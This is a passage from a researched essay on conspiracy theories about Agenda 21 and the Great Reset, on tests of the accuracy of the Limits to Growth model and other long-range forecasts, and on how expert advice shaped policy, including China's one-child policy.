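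Trapenberg Frick, Weinzimmer and Waddell (2014), in *Stopping the UN's Agenda 21 policy on sustainable development*, found that legislators in 26 states introduced bills or resolutions against Agenda 21 in 2012 and 2013, more often in conservative states. Few passed, and CityLab's list, from the same researchers, gives five states where they had done so by November 2013: Utah, Alabama, Tennessee, South Dakota and Kansas.

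When Kansas legislators debated a resolution against Agenda 21 in May 2012, one supporter, Representative Greg Smith, admitted that some people "hear the Twilight Zone music go off" when it is mentioned, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Statehouse Live* reported. His colleague Dennis Hedke called the plan the most aggressive attack on American liberties they had ever seen. According to a resolution before the Iowa House, published by the Iowa Legislature, "national sovereignty is deemed a social injustice" under Agenda 21. But the governments at Rio affirmed in a separate declaration that states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources.

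Alabama went furthest. The Alabama Legislature's *SB477* (2012), which the governor signed, has two main parts:

- The state and its local governments may not adopt policies traceable to Agenda 21 that "deliberately or inadvertently infringe or restrict private property rights without due process".
- They may not make agreements with, pay or take money from the organisations that the UN has enlisted to help carry out Agenda 21.

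The first part changed little, because the constitution already forbids taking property without due process. The second could matter more, but the law does not list the organisations, so a county would have to work out which ones to avoid. Newman's *Alabama Adopts First Official State Ban on UN Agenda 21* (2012), published in a Birch Society magazine, celebrated the law as a victory over a UN "plot". The legislators had believed some false things about Agenda 21, but they were elected and could lawfully tell local governments which outside bodies to work with. The law was still in the Code of Alabama in 2022 (*Limitation on Certain Environmental or Developmental Policies Affecting Property Rights*, 2022).

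### The Great Reset

On 3 June 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, Schwab and Prince Charles launched the Great Reset. Schwab described the pandemic as "a rare but narrow window of opportunity to reflect, reimagine, and reset our world". The programme had three main aims:

- Governments would steer markets towards fairer results and reduce inequality.
- Governments and businesses would take climate change and racism more seriously, partly by investing in sustainable industries.
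- They would use new technology, which Schwab called the Fourth Industrial Revolution, to solve social problems.

Schwab mentioned a wealth tax and an end to fossil fuel subsidies, and he wrote a 280-page book on the subject with Thierry Malleret. But the Forum proposed few specific measures, so it was hard to say what a government would do differently if it agreed, and readers could fill in the details with what they hoped or feared. Schwab also announced an opportunity to remake the economy while people were dying and governments were keeping others at home, and even readers who trusted him might have found the timing tactless.

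*The 'Great Reset'* (Gallagher and O'Connor, 2024), a guide from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, traces how the conspiracy theory spread. Four days after the launch, someone posted a video on the site BitChute calling the programme a "New World Order power grab". The phrase "New World Order" refers to an older theory about a coming totalitarian world government.

People then found a slogan in a 2016 World Economic Forum video: "You'll own nothing. And you'll be happy." It came from an essay by Ida Auken, a Danish member of parliament, who imagined a city in 2030 where transport, housing and food were free and people borrowed everything they used. She later explained that this was not her utopia but a scenario of where the world could be heading, "for better and for worse". The video presented it as one of several predictions, much as many readers had treated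 the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* as forecasts. Conspiracy theorists then read the prediction as a plan. In January 2021 the Forum admitted in another video that the Great Reset slogan "hasn't gone down well".

The story spread most in November 2020, after a video of Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, circulated on Twitter. He had told a UN meeting in September that the pandemic had "provided an opportunity for a reset". The BBC found it unclear whether he meant the Forum's programme. By June 2021 the phrase "Great Reset" had received more than eight million interactions on Facebook and almost two million shares on Twitter. These figures do not measure how many users believed the theory, since critics and journalists used the phrase too.

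The theory had many versions. In one, the elite had planned the pandemic to bring about a socialist world government run by powerful capitalists. Believers pointed to Event 201, an exercise in October 2019 in which the Forum, the Gates Foundation and Johns Hopkins University rehearsed the response to an imaginary coronavirus. Officials hold such exercises because they expect a pandemic sooner or later, so the exercise is not evidence that anyone planned one. In antisemitic versions, people put Schwab's name in triple brackets, a code for Jews, or falsely claimed that he descended from the Rothschild banking family.

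As the lockdowns ended, the theory spread to climate policy. E&E News describes claims that governments would impose "climate lockdowns", confining people and taking away their cars to cut emissions. It lists several promoters who worked for groups that oppose energy regulation or that had received money from fossil fuel companies. This funding gives them a motive, but their claims fail because the Forum's programme contained no such lockdowns.

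### What people shared under #StopTheGreatReset

In November 2020 the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre started a petition against the Great Reset. For *The Great Reset and the Cultural Boundaries of Conspiracy Theory*, Christensen and Au (2023) collected about 16,000 tweets with the hashtag #StopTheGreatReset from 12 November to 20 February. Because tweets are short, they studied the material that people linked to. They chose 414 different items in English (164 articles and other texts, 133 videos, and 117 images, memes and animations) and sorted the arguments in them into themes.

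They counted 355 right-wing or libertarian political references and 163 left-wing ones, with some items containing both. Right-wing publications sometimes borrowed the left's complaints about corporate power. Three themes stood out:

- **Distrust of institutions.** Governments, universities, scientists and the press supposedly served the elite against ordinary, "authentic" citizens.
- **Opposition to globalism.** People explained local worries as the work of a world plot. One story connected the plot to jobs in Alberta's oil and gas industry, and another to cancelled Christmas events in Sydney.
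- **Fear of authoritarian control.** Masks, vaccines and lockdowns were the first steps towards tyranny, and ordinary people could still resist.

Christensen and Au think the theory appealed to people because it offered an explanation as large as the crisis and gave them something to do. They call it antidemocratic because none of its stories included the possibility that most voters wanted the health measures. In this respect the theory goes further than the sovereignty objection, which depends on letting majorities decide.

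The sample cannot show how widespread these beliefs were. The researchers chose a hashtag that opponents used, and only eight of the tweets in the sample had more than 100 retweets or likes, although some of the linked videos had over 100,000 views. The researchers also cite surveys, which are better evidence of the possible audience. In one by Elections Canada, 40% of respondents agreed that a small group secretly manipulating world events had caused certain significant events, including the pandemic. That statement is broad enough that people could agree with it without believing in the Great Reset plot.

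### The Freedom Convoy

In January 2022, Canadian truck drivers began to protest against a rule that they must be vaccinated to cross the American border. The protest grew into the Freedom Convoy, which drew about 10,000 people to central Ottawa, occupied it for more than three weeks and blocked border crossings. Robinson and Watson (2025), in *Conspiracy theory, anti-globalism, and the Freedom Convoy*, studied how its online supporters talked about the government. They read all 4,410 posts that mentioned the convoy between 1 January and 15 March on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. They added 518 items about the convoy and 46 about Davos from the Canadian outlet Rebel News, and 10 from Infowars, the site of the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones.

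Robinson and Watson define "conspiracist delegitimation" as the use of conspiracy claims to deny that a political authority is entitled to rule. They identify three mechanisms, which often overlap.

| Mechanism | What people do | Example from the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Externalisation | Blame foreign bodies for domestic decisions | The World Economic Forum imposed Canada's Covid rules |
| Personification | Reduce complicated events to one person's intentions | Trudeau takes orders from Schwab |
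| Othering | Present certain groups as enemies of the nation | "Globalists" as a coded word for Jews |

International bodies have little democratic legitimacy of their own, and conspiracy theorists use this to discredit elected governments. Trudeau had a mandate from Canadian voters, and provincial governments, also elected, had made many of the rules that the protesters opposed. The claim that Trudeau was a puppet of Schwab, whose Forum had no such mandate, implied that his election did not count.

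A fair question about the World Economic Forum can lead into conspiracy theory. In an Infowars interview, Ezra Levant of Rebel News pointed out that Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sat on the Forum's board. Voters could reasonably ask whether a minister should help run a private body that lobbies governments. But Infowars presenter Owen Shroyer claimed that Justin Trudeau was "not the prime minister of Canada" but the Forum's representative. Freeland's seat on the board is not evidence for that claim.

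Robinson and Watson's sources are better evidence of how the theory works than of what the truck drivers thought. Users of 4chan's politics board are often deliberately offensive, and many were probably nowhere near Ottawa. The researchers also do not report how many posts used each mechanism. They treated the sarcastic use of "trust the science" as close to conspiracy thinking, though someone might use the phrase only because they distrust a particular official.

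### American withdrawals and changes at Davos

Opposition to the UN's goals has since become American government policy. In March 2025 Edward Heartney, an American diplomat, told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected the Sustainable Development Goals and Agenda 2030, the plan that contains them. He said that they promoted "soft global governance" at the expense of American sovereignty and that voters had rejected such programmes in the 2024 election, but he did not allege a secret plot. His claim about voters is weak because the Goals were hardly an issue in that election, though an elected government needs no special vote to reject a non-binding plan.

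In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected with the UN. They included the climate convention signed at Rio and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. His administration called the bodies wasteful, badly run or contrary to American interests and sovereignty. The same month, the country completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization, which Trump accused of mishandling the pandemic and charging the United States too much.

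People can dispute these reasons with evidence about what a body costs and does. The older conspiracy claims fit the events poorly. Alan Keyes, a former presidential candidate, warned in 2012 that Agenda 21 would make the United States "a vassal of the United Nations", but a country under UN control could not leave 66 bodies on its president's order. The order also raised the question of whether Trump had a mandate at home, because the Senate had approved the climate convention in 1992 and he did not ask it to vote on leaving.

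The John Birch Society still wants state laws as well. Its magazine, The New American, treats Agenda 2030 as Agenda 21 under a new name and urges readers to ask their legislators for a complete ban. Both concern sustainable development, but they are separate texts that governments adopted 23 years apart.

Schwab stepped down as chair of the World Economic Forum in April 2025, and its board began investigating anonymous complaints about his conduct. In August the board announced that it had found no evidence of material wrongdoing, and it made Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, of the drug company Roche, interim co-chairs. The conspiracy theories held that Schwab ran the world's governments, yet he had been unable to stop his own board from investigating him. But the public had no say in choosing him or his successors, and politicians still wanted to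 be heard at Davos. Trump spoke there in January 2026, two weeks after he ordered the withdrawals.

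## Were the forecasts accurate?

A private group without a mandate has to justify itself mainly by its results, and the accuracy of its forecasts is the easiest result to check. Several researchers have compared forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s with what happened, but they disagree about how accurate the forecasts were, partly because they define success differently.

### Why the forecasts are hard to score

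Many of the forecasts were conditional. The MIT team's standard run described what would follow if the world made no major change of policy, so anyone checking its accuracy must first decide whether the world met that condition. Governments have since restricted some pollutants and promoted birth control, but have kept pursuing economic growth. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, writes that the book's readers did not take up its main recommendations. If so, the standard run is reasonable to test.

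The wording was often vague as well. The team wrote that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within the next hundred years. Hayes cites this as one of the book's "blunt statements about the future", but nobody can show that it is wrong until 2072. Critics have also wrongly claimed that the book predicted exhausted resources or a global collapse by 2000. Turner found this mistake even in a 2002 report from the United Nations Environment Programme. According to Turner, the world economy is still growing in 2000 in all of the book's runs.

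Accuracy is also hard to judge because different forecasts can agree for decades. Suppose one forecaster expects output to grow by 2% a year for ever, and another expects the same growth until 2030 and then a crash. Their forecasts would score identically against data up to 2020.

Warnings can also change the outcome, so a forecaster whose predicted disaster does not happen may say that the warning worked. To check this, anyone assessing the forecast has to find out what people did in response and whether it was enough to prevent the disaster.

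Forecasters can claim that their warning prevented a disaster only if their forecast was conditional. The biologist Paul Ehrlich made an unconditional forecast in *The Population Bomb* (1968), writing that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Farmers in Asia raised their harvests with new varieties of wheat and rice, and no famine on that scale occurred, so his forecast failed. The MIT team's forecast was conditional, but its defenders cannot easily say both that the world ignored the warning and that the warning prevented the disaster.

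### Turner's tests of World3

Turner, then at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the 1972 runs: the standard run, a run with many technical improvements, and the stable world. He left out earlier years because the modellers had fitted World3 to them. He used eight variables: population, birth rate, death rate, food per person, industrial output per person, services per person, non-renewable resources and pollution.

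His main measure was the normalised root mean square deviation:

deviation = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

If the data are 100, 110 and 120 and the model gives 105, 110 and 110, the squared errors are 25, 0 and 100. Their average is 41.7, its square root is 6.5, and dividing that by 110 gives a deviation of about 6%. In the standard run, the deviation was below 20% for every variable except the death rate. The other two runs fitted much worse. They generally overestimated food, services and goods per person, and produced less than half the observed pollution.

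Some of the agreement between the standard run in *The Limits to Growth* and later data is weaker than it looks. The run's population figures were accurate partly because its errors in the birth and death rates cancelled out. No one can measure all pollution as a single total, so Turner used the rise in carbon dioxide since 1900 as a proxy. For services he used literacy and electricity consumption, and by 2000 these two measures differed by about 20%.

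The resource data matter most, because resource shortages cause the collapse in the standard run. Turner assumed that metals would not run short and used high and low estimates of the fuels originally in the ground. By these estimates, between 76% and 91% of the fuels remained in 2000. The standard run was about 5% below the low estimate, while the technology run closely matched the high one. Which run fit the data better therefore depended on the original amount of fuel, which nobody knew.

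Turner argued that a basic flaw in one part of World3 would probably have spread through its links and spoiled the other results. This is a fair defence of the parts that were already affecting the results by 2000, but on his data, resource extraction was still cheap and the modelled harm from pollution was still tiny. He accepted that fully confirming the model would require either the collapse itself or independent evidence that its thresholds were accurate.

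In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, Turner (2014) extended most of the data to 2010 and again found that the standard run fitted best. He also took dates from that run, although the MIT team had called exact timing meaningless. Industrial output per person would fall steeply from about 2015, the death rate would rise from about 2020, and population would fall by half a billion per decade from about 2030. He thought the early stages of collapse might already have begun.

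Turner also looked for evidence of the mechanism. Energy return on investment is the energy that a source supplies divided by the energy needed to obtain it. If machines in mining and drilling use about as much energy per dollar of capital as other machines do, then:

share of capital used to obtain resources ≈ 1 / energy return on investment

Estimates of the energy obtained from oil per unit of energy used to produce it ranged from 10 to 20, which means production uses 5% to 10% of the energy obtained. This agrees with the share of capital that World3 assigns to obtaining resources when about half the resource is left. But the model's share starts at 5%, and the collapse happens because it later rises to 50% and more, which Turner's figures do not test.

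He had a better answer to the critics who said that changing three numbers by 10% prevents the collapse. When he made those changes, output per person stayed level for decades and then fell. The changes delayed the collapse, so the date in the standard run is less reliable, but the overall pattern still holds.

### Later tests favour other runs

Herrington's 2021 paper *Update to limits to growth* compared the 2004 version of World3 with newer data. This version adds two variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint, which measures people's demands on nature. Herrington also added the run with doubled resources, in which pollution causes the collapse.

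Herrington compared the runs with data on the level of each variable, its recent rate of change and its deviation over time. She counted a run as a closest fit for a variable if no other run did better and at least one set of data fell within her limits on all these measures, so tied runs all counted. The technology run was a closest fit seven times, doubled resources six, the standard run four and the stable world three. For two variables, no run was close enough.

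In both of the top-ranked runs in Herrington's study, growth stops within about a decade of the study. The run with doubled resources then ends in collapse, while the technology run declines more moderately. Herrington warned that new data could easily change the ranking, since the runs hardly differ before 2020 and she often had to separate them by their recent rates of change.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) changed the model to fit the data. A computer varied 35 selected parameters one at a time, keeping the value of each that most reduced the total deviation from eight data sets. The total fell from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272. The run with doubled resources deviated slightly more than the standard run, at 0.347. These figures are not comparable with Turner's because the researchers compared yearly growth rates instead of levels for five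 of the eight data sets.

In the recalibrated run, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. However, some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%, and the delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to 116. The fit also became worse for food and human welfare. Letting a computer adjust many parameters can bring a model closer to past data without making it a better description of the world.

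Nebel and colleagues wrote that the timing of the peak was unreliable and that the model's relationships were valid only for "the rising edge", the period before decline. Their results therefore cannot show what a collapse would be like.

In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) treat this series of studies as evidence that World3 is broadly sound. They write that Nebel's group moved the collapse back by fifty years, but the group moved the peak of pollution. They also added data centres to the model, assumed that these would increase pollution, and found that pollution rose. This shows that researchers can extend World3, but it does not test the model's accuracy.

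Their review also covers a less alarming recalibration by Pasqualino and colleagues in 2015, which used data from 1995 to 2012. Services had grown much more than in the run with doubled resources, and farmers had produced more food with less damage to the land. Pasqualino's group did not run its version into the future, so it could not say whether these changes were enough to prevent a collapse.

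### Does the fit support the forecast of collapse?

Turner favoured the standard run, Herrington favoured two others, and Nebel's group placed the world between the standard run and the doubled-resources run. They used different versions of the model and different scoring rules, but largely similar data. If the choice of method can change which run fits best, the data do not yet clearly distinguish between the runs.

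Critics also object that decades of growth cannot test a prediction that growth will reverse. None of these studies compared World3 with a simple extension of past trends, so they cannot show that its 150 or so equations predicted any better. Hayes contrasts World3 with climate models, which rely on well-understood physics and decades of carefully checked measurements. The social and economic parts of World3 have no equally reliable laws to build on.

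Some critics think that the errors also share a direction, towards pessimism. Herrington's figures for the run with doubled resources give them partial support.

| Variable | The model's error in the latest year of data |
|---|---|
| Population | 5% too low |
| Death rate | 8% too high |
| Food per person | 14% too low |
| Ecological footprint | 19% too high |
| Services per person | 10% to 13% too high |
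| Pollution | 20% too low on one measure, 65% too high on the other |

The model underestimated population and food supply, and overestimated the death rate and the availability of services. Herrington measured pollution by carbon dioxide and discarded plastic, which gave opposite results, so her figures do not show whether the model overestimated pollution, the cause of the collapse in this run. Turner had found that carbon dioxide rose somewhat more slowly up to 2010 than pollution did in the standard run.

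Events since 2014 have not supported Turner's dates. Nebel's group found that industrial output was growing more slowly but saw no turning point, eight years after the steep fall should have begun. The group also noted that the death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. This matches the standard run's date, but the obvious cause was Covid-19, which the model does not include, and the rate fell again after the pandemic.

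### What would separate the runs

The coming decades should provide a better test, because the runs then require different things to happen.

| Run | What should happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Extraction takes much more capital, industrial output per person falls, and population follows | Output from about 2015, population from about 2030 |
| Doubled resources | Growth stops, then pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives | Growth stops by about 2030 |
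| Comprehensive technology | Polluting emissions fall 10% below their 2000 level, then 48% below it, and output declines moderately | Emissions by 2020 and 2040, growth stops by about 2030 |
| Stable world | People choose small families and limit industrial output | From 2002 |

The technology run has already failed one of these tests, because global carbon dioxide emissions were far higher in 2020 than in 2000. Yet Herrington found this run closest to the data most often, so a run can evidently match the results for a time even when its assumptions are false.

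The most useful data will be industrial output and food per person over the 2030s, the share of investment spent on obtaining fuels and metals, and life expectancy. The crude death rate is a poor guide because it rises as a population ages, even if health at each age stays the same. Several years of data are needed to tell a lasting decline from a recession.

If output and food per person are still rising in 2040, both collapse runs will be wrong, at least about timing. Defenders could then assume even more resources and move the collapse later, as the run with doubled resources already partly does. Unless they say in advance how much more they would allow, no result could count against the model.

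### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Ehrlich made a much easier forecast to score when he accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon. Simon believed that human inventiveness would keep making raw materials cheaper, and let Ehrlich choose the materials. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

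Paul Ehrlich bet Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990. World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which was how much value $1,000 worth of the metals had lost.

The result was clear but depended heavily on the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of rising commodity prices. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) applied the same bet to every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of the time.

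This finding does not prove Ehrlich right about scarcity, because prices also depend on wars, recessions and producers' agreements. A metal can become more expensive for a decade without the world running out of it. The bet refuted his forecast for the 1980s, but it was too short and narrow to settle whether resources limit growth. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a bet on fifteen other trends, including global temperature and carbon dioxide. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself, and the two sides never agreed on a broader test.

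### A hundred innovations

Technology forecasts are usually easier to score than forecasts of collapse, because people can see whether a machine exists. Kahn and Wiener called the hundred technical innovations on their list in *The Year 2000* "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) scored the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

Fewer than half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener forecast had appeared by the time they predicted. The share was about 80% in computers and communications and below 50% in every other field. They correctly expected home computers and suggested that people might carry pocket phones. They also expected human hibernation, as well as artificial moons that would light large areas at night.

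Albright attributed the difference to the steady trends behind computing. Electronic components kept getting cheaper and more powerful for decades, so a forecaster could extend the trend and ask what it would make possible. Medicine, housing and transport had no comparable trend. The list as a whole is still overconfident, since someone who calls a hundred things very likely should expect most of them to happen. Some entries, such as multiple uses for lasers, were also so broad that they could hardly fail.

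Gordon and Helmer's 1964 panels had similarly mixed results. They forecast a moon base by 1984, and a Mars landing and commercial fusion power by 2000, none of which happened. Even their population forecasts were too low, by about half a billion people for 1984 and by a billion, or about 16%, for 2000.

### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists' record

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether the record of past futurists was a good reason to dismiss long-range forecasts, including those about AI. He commissioned a research group, Arb, to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he judged that Asimov had done well and Heinlein badly, with Clarke in between. He concluded that futurists' record was too mixed to justify ignoring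 everyone who makes long-range forecasts, though he did not claim that futurists were reliable.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, was much harsher the same year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He started from a Wikipedia list of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil and Alvin Toffler, and found that most were right no more than about 10% of the time. He scored Kurzweil at about 7%. Kurzweil had scored his own predictions about 2009 at 86%, though the two men did not assess the same list of predictions.

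Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they studied different groups, three novelists and a list of professional futurists, neither of which is a random sample. Differences in scoring probably explain more of the disagreement. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with an even chance of being right, a scorer who marks the parts separately will on average give 50%, while one who requires all three to be right will give 12.5%. Luu was strict about details and dates, and he thought Arb's scoring was too generous to vague claims.

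Neither method measures how hard the predictions were. Someone who gets three out of ten right when all ten seemed almost impossible shows more knowledge than someone who gets nine out of ten safe predictions right. A fair comparison needs a baseline, such as what an informed person would have expected at the time, which is difficult to reconstruct fifty years later.

Luu found better records among people who knew a field in detail or committed to exact terms. The programmer Steve Yegge was right about half the time on the software industry, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all of his settled public bets. But Caplan could choose his bets, and he often bet against dramatic change, which is a good way to win but would miss the rare disasters that global projects warn about.

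### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by collecting forecasts before the events. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics to give probabilities for clearly defined outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. He collected tens of thousands of answers between the 1980s and 2003.

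When forecasts are stated as probabilities, a scorer can distinguish a confident mistake from a cautious one. A common method is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

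In Tetlock's study, experts on average did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists did little better than well-informed people from other fields, much as Sackman had suspected of Delphi panels. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything by one large theory. This is a reason for caution about forecasts of the whole world that rely on a single mechanism, although the study did not cover computer models such as World3.

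Most of Tetlock's questions covered periods of a few years, and he later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. In his subsequent forecasting tournaments, the best volunteers did much better, but mostly on questions whose answers were known within a year. These results cannot show how well anyone can forecast fifty or a hundred years ahead.

Tetlock and colleagues published a longer test in 2023, using forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Both subjects usually change slowly, so the test favoured long-range forecasting, but specialists beat other forecasters only on nuclear weapons.

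### What accuracy can justify

Forecasters have done best over short periods, or where a steady trend continued, as in computing. They have done worse at predicting when inventions that needed a breakthrough would arrive, and the evidence that they can predict sudden reversals, such as a global collapse, is weakest. The MIT team's standard run correctly projected that growth would continue past 2000, but its importance depended on what it projected for later years.

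Warnings also shouldn't be judged only by how often they come true, because even an unlikely disaster can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. A group that issued many warnings, each with a 15% chance of coming true, could be wrong 85% of the time and still give good advice. But it would have to state the probability beforehand, or it could excuse any failure by saying the risk was always small. The MIT team made a much stronger claim, calling collapse "the most probable result".

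Accuracy cannot give a group legitimacy when governments have to decide, because nobody knows yet whether the forecast is right. A group that describes one century also lacks the record of a weather service, which makes thousands of similar forecasts that people check every day. The group can partly make up for this by naming results to expect within five or ten years and saying which of them would change its mind, as Turner's dates allowed others to do for World3. Even then, its success would support its analysis more than its remedies. Someone who correctly predicts an oil shortage may have no special knowledge of whether people should respond with rationing, higher prices or nuclear power.

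## How expert warnings became policy

Defenders of private expert groups say these groups only advise, and the politicians who follow the advice are accountable for the results. If so, it hardly matters that nobody appointed the Club of Rome, since its reports could do no harm until someone in office acted on them.

This defence assumes that politicians can judge the advice and reject it, and that the people affected by a bad decision can vote out the politicians who made it. Both were broadly true in western Europe in the 1970s, but not in China.

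### What European politicians did with the report

In July 1971, before the book came out, the British government's chief scientific adviser, Alan Cottrell, told colleagues that Forrester's approach was the most important development of its kind since Keynes's *General Theory*, the foundation of post-war economic policy. He invited Dennis Meadows to a discussion in London. Edward Heath's government then set up a committee on future world trends. Seefried found in the archives that the committee worried about population growth in poorer countries and Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials, but that criticism of economic growth played no part in its work.

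Sicco Mansholt, a Dutch socialist at the European Commission, took the message much more literally. After seeing the MIT team's results, he wrote to the Commission's president in February 1972 that Europe should stop aiming for maximum growth and plan for lower material consumption. Mansholt became president the next month, but his colleague Raymond Barre opposed the plan, and the Commission did not adopt it.

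In West Germany, the Social Democrats put "quality of life" in the title of their 1972 election manifesto and won the election. President Lyndon Johnson had used the phrase in 1964, before the book was published. Erhard Eppler, a leading Social Democrat, combined it with the MIT team's findings to argue for "free democratic socialism". Chancellor Willy Brandt accepted that purely quantitative growth did damage, but considered the slogan of zero growth a mockery of the poor. The Christian Democrat Richard von Weizsäcker wanted "qualitative" growth within a market economy.

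Other readers drew authoritarian conclusions. In January 1972 the British magazine *The Ecologist*, which had apparently seen the book in advance, published *A Blueprint for Survival*, written by the magazine's editor, Edward Goldsmith, and others. *A Blueprint for Survival* called for small, self-sufficient communities under a state with the power to control population. Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democratic member of the German parliament, argued in a 1975 book that a strong state, if necessary a dictatorship, should limit births and consumption. He later left his party and helped found the Greens.

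The MIT team had said very little about practical steps, so readers could supply their own. It is therefore unfair to blame the team for the dictatorship Gruhl envisioned, but the study gave democratic readers no better guidance than authoritarian ones. In Europe this did limited harm because Gruhl and Goldsmith had to persuade voters, and neither came close to governing.

### Song Jian and the control of population

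China's one-child policy is much harder to reconcile with the claim that advice is harmless. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2003), who studied the policy's origins partly by talking to insiders, concluded that its core ideas came from Western science, in particular the Club of Rome's work. Marketplace (2010) notes that no minutes of the key meetings are public, so historians depend heavily on participants' memories.

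The central figure in her account is Song Jian, a missile scientist trained in the Soviet Union. According to *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010), he was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. Song worked on control theory, the mathematics of steering a system, such as a missile, towards a target.

In Greenhalgh's account, Song came across European work on population control at a congress of control engineers in Helsinki in 1978. The Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder remembers meeting him earlier, as Waning describes in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*. Song visited the technical university in Twente with a Chinese delegation in the spring of 1975. When they ran out of things to talk about, Olsder took him for a beer and told him about his group's population research, which the Club of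 Rome had inspired. They met again in Helsinki, but Olsder learned only in 2008 that Song had used the model.

Olsder and Strijbos, in *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, describe a population with this equation:

∂*p*/∂*t* + ∂*p*/∂*r* = −*μ*(*r*)*p*

Here *p* is the number of people of age *r* at time *t*, and *μ*(*r*) is the death rate at that age. In the equation, everyone ages at the same speed and some people die at each age. The planner chooses the number of births, aiming to reach a smaller population as quickly as possible.

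With no other conditions, the planner would cut births to their final level at once and wait one lifetime. But this could leave too few workers to support the old, so Olsder and Strijbos required a minimum share of the population to be of working age. In their simplest example, everyone lives to the same age and works for the first half of life, and at least a third of the population must be working. Births can then fall to half their old level at first, to a quarter after half a lifetime, and to an eighth after a full lifetime.

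The two mathematicians wrote that they were "not concerned with the social and political problems" of such a programme. They also noted that they had set no minimum fertility level.

### A target of 700 million

Song and his colleagues applied the same kind of mathematics to China. As the demographer Geoffrey McNicoll explains in *Optimum Population*, they calculated that the country could sustain 700 million people in the long run, when it already had nearly a billion. They then looked for a path of fertility that met these conditions:

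- The population eventually settles at 700 million.
- It never exceeds 1.2 billion.
- Women have at least one child each on average.
- The number of old people per worker stays below a fixed maximum.
- The transition is smooth.

Among such paths, they chose the one with the fewest person-years above the target of 700 million. A year with a billion people adds 300 million person-years to the total. On that path, fertility falls quickly to one child per woman, stays there for fifty years and then returns to the level that keeps a population constant.

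Song's group had therefore built the one-child figure into their calculation. They penalized every person above 700 million but put no penalty on preventing births, so the best path was bound to push fertility towards the lowest level they allowed. If they had set the minimum at 1.5 children, they would probably have recommended 1.5.

Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan also warned that China was on course for 4.26 billion people by 2080, according to Free Malaysia Today's *The end of China’s one-child policy, 10 years later* (2026). Reaching that number from about a billion in 1980 would require growth of roughly 1.5% a year, which is about the rate if women keep having three children each. But Chinese fertility had halved in the previous ten years, so there was little reason to think this was likely.

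McNicoll notes that the calculations left out the human costs of following such a path. They did not account for forced abortions, parents' preference for sons, or what officials would do to families who disobeyed. Greenhalgh also criticised the data as flimsy. Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese specialist, objected to the plan but could not stop it.

### How much was the Club's doing?

The sociologist Martin Whyte and the demographers Wang Feng and Cai Yong give a more political account in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015). They show that compulsion began well before Song's projections. From the early 1970s, under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", officials enforced late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and limits of two children in cities and three in the countryside. Local workers recorded women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised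 pregnancies to have abortions.

Fertility in China fell from almost six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. That drop made up at least 70% of the decline up to 2015. White, in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*, traces the state's claim to regulate childbearing to the 1950s. The one-child limit and the leaders' determination to enforce it were new.

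Deng Xiaoping and other leaders wanted income per person to rise faster, and by 1978 they were already considering a one-child limit. Song's projections came afterwards, and Whyte and colleagues treat them as a scientific-sounding justification for something the leaders already wanted. Greenhalgh gives Song more weight, arguing in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that he broke a political deadlock by persuading the leaders that his solution was the only way out.

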